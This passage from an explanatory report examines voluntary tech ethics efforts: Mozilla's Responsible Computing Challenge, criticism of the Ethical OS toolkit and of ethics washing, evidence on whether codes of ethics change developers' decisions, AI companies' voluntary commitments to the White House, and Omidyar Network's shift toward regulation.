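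The movement's larger hope, that integrating ethics into computer science courses produces graduates who reason ethically about what they build, is still unproven. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a position paper in favor of integration, describes this as the deepest claim. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had tested it for courses in theoretical computer science.

### How many students, and what lasted

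Mozilla's 2022 review reports more than 100 classes and more than 15,000 students in total for the first winners. It also reports 20,000 students at the University of California, Berkeley, alone, at about 7,000 a year across three of its largest classes. The two student counts cannot both be right if they count the same thing. Mozilla's current page lists 26,385 students for the first US round, which would leave about 6,400 for the other 16 winners if Berkeley had 20,000. That fits the smaller counts in the review, such as over 700 students at Allegheny College and about 600 at Santa Clara.

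The newer total is probably better, and it works out to roughly $130 of grant money per student. But someone who took two of Berkeley's courses may count twice, and the empty seats at Harvard show that students can enroll in a course without hearing the ethics lesson.

Jobs and course requirements are easier to verify. Northeastern created two permanent teaching posts shared between philosophy and computer science, with the modules counting as one course in each teacher's load. Haverford overhauled its introductory sequence and added a required course. Colby College, which worked with Bowdoin, made its computing ethics course one of two requirements in a new AI concentration. The Challenge would not have funded a full ethics course like that by itself. Harvard now runs modules in about 24 courses a year and employs a permanent program director, but its program started in 2017, so the Challenge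 helped it grow but did not create it. The review has an entry for every first-round winner except the University of California, Davis.

Colorado's team found that instructors generally liked the idea of teaching ethics but faced barriers and needed institutional support, including colleagues to talk to about it. *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (2022), a survey of computing educators, lists such barriers: too little time, no incentive, no control over course content, and a feeling that ethics belongs to another department or does not apply to the topic.

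Some of the grant money went toward these problems. Bemidji State University had experts review more than 40 teaching modules so that instructors could see what each one required before adopting it. The winners also wrote the Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook, a collection of best practices. Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge Playbook* lists Brown, Columbia, Georgetown and Miami Dade among the contributors.

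Grosz and colleagues at Harvard consider the computing professor's full participation crucial and want funding for postdoctoral philosophers. Kopec and colleagues at Northeastern reply that their program got its results with neither, since some of its modules ran with minimal input from the professors. Their results show that a cheap program can produce modest changes in attitude, but they did not compare modules with and without closer involvement from professors, so it may still add something.

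### The money since 2022

In August 2022, Mozilla announced that the Challenge would expand to Kenya and India with help from USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. Mozilla's *Responsible Computing Challenge* puts the awards there at up to $1.2 million. In October 2023, Mozilla announced a second US round of $2.225 million for 15 institutions, six of which mainly serve or have historically served minority students (Mozilla, 2023). These projects were less centered on computer science departments than earlier ones. One at Prairie View A&M was about rural communities, and one at Michigan introduced students to the digital culture of disabled people.

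| Round | Universities | Students reached, by Mozilla's count |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 17 | 26,385 |
| Kenya, 2023 | 8 | 2,847 |
| India, 2023 | 9 | 1,843 |
| United States, 2023 | 15 | 31,889 |
| South Africa, 2025 | 8 | 1,247 |
| United States, 2026 | 9 | just started |

For the third US round, Mozilla and the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities, expected to make ten grants of up to $125,000 each over two years. Mozilla has now named nine winners, including New York University, Spelman College, the University of Texas at Austin and UMBC, which had also won in 2019. Mozilla's list of winners shows that the program was still active in March 2026, although Civic Tech Field Guide's *Responsible Computing Challenge* entry listed it as inactive then.

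Omidyar Network seems to have stopped funding the Challenge. It was still a funder in 2023, but Mozilla now lists only Mellon as a current funder, and the 2026 call names only Mozilla and Mellon as supporters.

It is harder to tell how losing USAID, which the US government shut down in 2025, affected the program. Kenya and India have each had only one group of winners. The lost funding could be the reason, or Mozilla may have planned only one round in each country. Mozilla does not appear to have said publicly which it was. The program did not withdraw from Africa, since the South African universities joined in 2025.

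## Can voluntary ethics change what technology companies do?

The Ethical OS and the Challenge both try to influence what people notice and care about. Neither gives anyone the power to stop a product, and most criticism of voluntary tech ethics is ultimately about this lack of power.

### Business needs and structural questions

Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of computing, praised the toolkit's risk zones. But he said that the toolkit favors business needs, assumes a largely unregulated industry and narrows structural questions to individual conduct. In the case of the imaginary companion app, six people can settle in an afternoon whether the designer should add a break reminder, which is a question of individual conduct. Their decision doesn't address the structural question of whether anyone should make money from lonely people's attachment to software.

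The point about business has some support. In Pardes's *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters* (2018), one of the people behind the toolkit hoped it would lead to designs that are good for the world and "good for your longer-term bottom line." Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) treats this remark as typical of how the industry presents ethics. The two goals are often compatible, but a team needs the most help when they conflict. The assumption about regulation is easier to defend, because the American industry was largely unregulated in 2018 and a workbook for companies had to work within that situation.

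Goldman replied that the toolkit was scaffolding for later steps. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) partly supports her. It treats whether to develop a piece of software at all as a question of business ethics, beyond the developer's reach, but argues that engineers can still deliberate well about the choices they control. On that view, a workbook for teams is fine if somebody else takes up the larger question, but the toolkit's makers never settled who would. Stark's criticism of the framing therefore stands, though Goldman never presented the toolkit as sufficient.

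In a 2019 essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, Sara Watson used the toolkit's own vocabulary to describe it, calling the Ethical OS "a future signal" of the industry's efforts to correct course. On this reading, the toolkit matters mainly as an early sign of something larger, which Watson later looked for. Siegel Family Endowment's *Sara M. Watson reflects on the importance of building a responsible tech ecosystem* describes her research into companies' responsible technology teams and their potential to influence what companies build and buy.

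### When the manager disagrees

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits and found very little help for an engineer who works through a checklist and finds a serious problem, but whose manager wants to ship within days. They searched research papers and Google in mid-2021, collected 57 candidates, and dropped 30, including five for systems other than AI and seven that seemed to have few users. Technology companies helped create 16 of the remaining 27.

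The researchers examined who each toolkit was for and what work it involved. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when their text described fairness as a social problem too. Many advised teams to consult the people a system affects but gave little guidance on how to do it. Others relied on discussion within the team, which helps only if the team can agree and has the authority to act. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically by the technology worker Kat Zhou, had resources for workplace organizing.

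The sample included neither Omidyar kit, possibly because both cover technology in general and most of the search terms were about AI. The study is therefore evidence about toolkits as a type, and the Ethical Explorer Pack is a partial exception because its field guide has advice on persuading managers. Wong and colleagues recommend such advice but warn that a case made in business terms can end up serving business priorities. They would prefer that toolkits support collective action, such as unions and walkouts.

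Evidence on the strength of this pressure is limited. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners, and 14 of the 22 who prioritized deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who prioritized satisfying investors. These groups are tiny, but the result fits Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019), which reported that for staff responsible for ethics, "moral victories can look like punishment" while questionable products earn bonuses. Good advice on persuasion may win over an undecided manager, but it is less likely to work on one whose bonus depends on the launch, so the objection is stronger than the Pack's answer to it.

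Drawing on earlier reviews, Tomasz Hollanek argues more broadly in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits* (2024) that most toolkits reduce ethics to a box-ticking exercise for engineers and leave out the politics, which limits their power to change anything. This criticism applies less to the Ethical OS than to a program that computes a fairness score, since the toolkit's questions are open and one of its zones is about state surveillance. Hollanek still wants people to use toolkits, but without overselling them, and Wong and colleagues say much the same.

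### Ethics washing

Green makes the most general case against tech ethics, and he names both the Ethical OS and the Challenge as examples of its rise. He argues that its principles are too vague to settle a decision and that nobody enforces them. Companies adopt the parts that suit their business, and attention goes to individual engineers, who usually have little say over strategy. In his view, companies can therefore use talk of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing their conduct, a practice known as ethics washing.

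Green's examples are strong. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, four of whom were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked on "Red Lines" that AI should not cross, and said that industry representatives watered them down. Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after objecting to a paper she had co-written on the harms of large language models. When Facebook and Twitter announced that they would spend more on privacy, security and fighting abuse, their share prices fell. Omidyar Network's lab had hoped in 2018 that markets would push companies to behave, but investors disliked paying for fixing the problems as well as the scandal itself.

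Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks some of its critics go too far. She calls their mistake "ethics bashing" and traces it to at least three misunderstandings: that ethics is just a communications strategy, that it is an alternative to political organizing, and that moral philosophy is academic theorizing with little practical use.

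Green's own material supports Bietti on organizing. The Google engineers who protested against the company's work on software for analyzing military drone footage organized around a moral claim, that "Google should not be in the business of war." Green does not propose giving up on ethics either; he thinks the real dispute is over what it includes and who gets to define it. He is right about how companies have used ethics, but as Bietti argues, that is no reason to stop asking what companies ought to do.

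The charge of ethics washing does not fit Omidyar Network very well, since the firm was also funding work on regulation. But a company could easily use the Ethical OS this way, by holding a workshop, publishing a photograph of it and changing nothing, and outsiders would be unable to tell. There appear to be no documented cases of this, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the toolkit doesn't require companies to keep records that could reveal it.

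### Fortunes from technology

Inside Philanthropy, David Callahan's publication on giving, raised a different objection in 2019, that the people who got rich from technology had chosen a mild remedy for its effects. *In an Era of Tech Regret* called the Challenge "a gentle inoculation" and noted that business ethics classes had hardly stopped corporate abuses. Few donors had taken up harsher measures, such as breaking up companies or banning certain technologies. The article suggested that wealthy insiders who really wanted to make amends might try "wresting some of that power" from the industry.

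The same article conceded that education is a worthy target and that the Challenge's leaders had described it as one of many needed solutions. Donors can also pay for work that takes years to show results. In an interview published by Bridgespan (2026), someone who worked in the area credits philanthropy with helping to organize public interest technology into a field, which by 2021 was established enough for a discussion at the White House.

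Private funders can easily withdraw their money, however. Michelle Flores Vryn, in Nonprofit Quarterly, gives the example of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder and his wife. It withdrew from earlier commitments to schools and now puts much of its money into technology and biomedical research. Omidyar Network's apparent exit from the Challenge is a smaller example.

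The article's objection was a fair criticism of the Challenge but turned out to be wrong about Omidyar Network. Kubzansky had already said a few months earlier that the firm would look "upstream on the rules of the game", according to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World*, and it went on to support antitrust cases against the largest technology companies.

### Do codes change what developers decide?

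McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill ran the best-known experiment, published as *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations based mainly on real dilemmas.

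The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have built the cheating software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and it was too small to detect a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general statement of standards. That is still useful to know, because most organizations already make such statements.

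The study adapted a 1998 experiment on business students, which had also found no significant effect. No later study appears to have repeated it with developers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The wider evidence is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

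One result suggests that the Ethical OS's method could work better than a code of ethics. None of the nineteen students who mentioned recognizing the Volkswagen story would have built the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. Students who follow the news may simply be more careful, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing a decision with an infamous case might influence developers. The toolkit's scenarios and signals are meant to work in a similar way.

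Newer work also suggests that discussion raises awareness of ethical issues more than documents do. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) points out that hundreds of guidelines now exist and that an engineer can know fairness matters without knowing how to build a fair system. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 small groups discussed ethical problems in technology design together with AI agents, and participants became more sensitive to ethical issues. The study did not examine whether they acted differently at work.

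### Did AI companies keep their promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behavior. A company scored a point for each indicator it met, judged by what it had published by the end of 2024.

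| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest, Apple | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. The zeros probably overstate the failure, because some of these companies hardly develop models of their own, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a low score can mean that a company didn't disclose what it was doing.

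The average score could also overstate the commitments' effect, because Wang and colleagues could not establish what the companies would have done without them. Early signatories tended to score higher, which might mean that the commitments worked over time or that the largest AI developers signed first. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, fit each company's role and include evidence that the public can check.

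Even so, these were public promises by named companies to a government. A company that works through the Ethical OS in private has promised nothing, so we should probably expect less of it.

### Release standards and discussion guides

A company can bind itself more tightly by adopting a release standard, which a product must meet before it goes on sale. Such a standard can be just as voluntary as a discussion guide. A team that finishes the Ethical OS has a list of concerns, and somebody then decides how much each one matters, usually with the launch date and revenue in mind. With a release standard, the company decides in advance what it will measure and what result is too bad to ship. If the product fails, the company has to hold it back or openly break its own rule, a choice the founder of the companion app never had to face.

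The weakness of a release standard is that the company writes it, runs the tests and can relax it. The company has the least reason to relax it when its ethical and commercial interests roughly match, as with an app that leaks its users' conversations. The "I miss you" message was a harder case because it worked exactly as the company wanted. A release standard could cover such messages too, but someone would have to write a rule that went against the company's commercial interest.

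### Where Omidyar Network went next

By early 2021 the firm's own staff had given up on executives. Drinkwater and Williams, in *Our year in responsible tech*, wrote that executives had "no incentive" to regulate themselves, since they answer to shareholders who want the highest profit. This was a large change from 2018, when the lab had counted on companies' self-interest. (It was not a complete one, since the same review warned that unethical behavior brings "reputation, regulatory, and talent risk", which sounds like an incentive.)

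The firm hoped that workers and the law would change technology companies. It helped launch the Solidarity Fund at Coworker, a worker-support organization, for employees and contractors who had faced retaliation for organizing. It took on Ifeoma Ozoma to advise on making whistleblowing easier, paid for a school that taught technology workers about creative protest, and promised "new mechanisms for accountability." Drinkwater and Williams also credited the firm with providing a roadmap for the antitrust cases that federal and state authorities brought against the largest technology companies. The firm still listed the Ethical Explorer Pack as one of several tools.

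These programs come much closer to what Wong and colleagues recommended, and their paper cites Ozoma's handbook for technology workers where it discusses collective action. A card deck can help an engineer raise a concern, and a solidarity fund can help pay their rent if the employer retaliates. But the fund doesn't make the employer listen, and the 2021 review has no figures on how many people it had helped.

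The firm has since moved further toward law. Omidyar Network's *Governance of Tech* (online in August 2026) says the firm supports antitrust enforcement, privacy protections, publicly owned AI infrastructure and new laws on how employers use AI to monitor staff. The firm also supports groups concerned with how AI companions affect children and teenagers, the kind of harm that the companion app's team tried to address. Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* lists regulations and accountability structures as part of its strategy. In *Shaping an Inclusive AI Future with Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network*, Deb, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on social media and democracy, says the firm's grants go to civil society groups for policy, advocacy and new models of governance. Associated Press' *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026) introduced Michele Jawando, who has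 a background in law, as the next chief executive.

Omidyar Network still supports voluntary action by investing in companies that it thinks put people first and helping corporations rethink their approach to online safety. Some of the change is also in emphasis, because other teams at the firm were already working on policy in 2018. But none of these recent pages presents a workbook or checklist for product teams as a way to change the industry. The firm still claims "Tech Fluency and Foresight" as one of its own strengths.
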